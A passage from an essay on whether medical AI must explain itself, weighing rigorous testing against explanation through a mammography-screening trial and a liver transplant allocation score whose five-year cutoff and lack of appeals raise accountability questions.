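Professional norms explain some medical decisions better than others. They can explain why a doctor prescribes a particular antibiotic, but not why one mole worried her and the next one didn't. We can say little about that judgment except that she has seen many moles, and we could say much the same about a classifier trained on pictures of moles.

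Da Silva would rely on rigorous testing instead of explanations, at least for lower-risk tools, and also finds the demand for explanation too vague to enforce. Supporters of the demand disagree about whether a model must be readable from the start or a post hoc explanation is enough, and they have no good technical definition of the understanding an explanation should produce.

Da Silva has the better case on detection. The MASAI trial gives women and radiologists more reason to trust the software than a heat map would, and requiring an explanation for each risk score could have kept the software out of use.

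Testing did less to justify the liver scheme. Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants didn't get worse. These benefits couldn't show whether the scheme had ranked younger patients fairly, and neither could publishing the list of considerations. The useful questions were why the score stopped at five years and who would answer for that choice. Both concern accountability, which Floridi and colleagues treat as one half of explicability.

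Patients could ask those questions without being able to design an allocation rule. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the Financial Times interviewed, repeatedly asked the health service to explain her score. It told her she wouldn't understand. She then found a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built, and used it to see how younger patients scored. The scheme had no appeals process in which she could use what she had learned.
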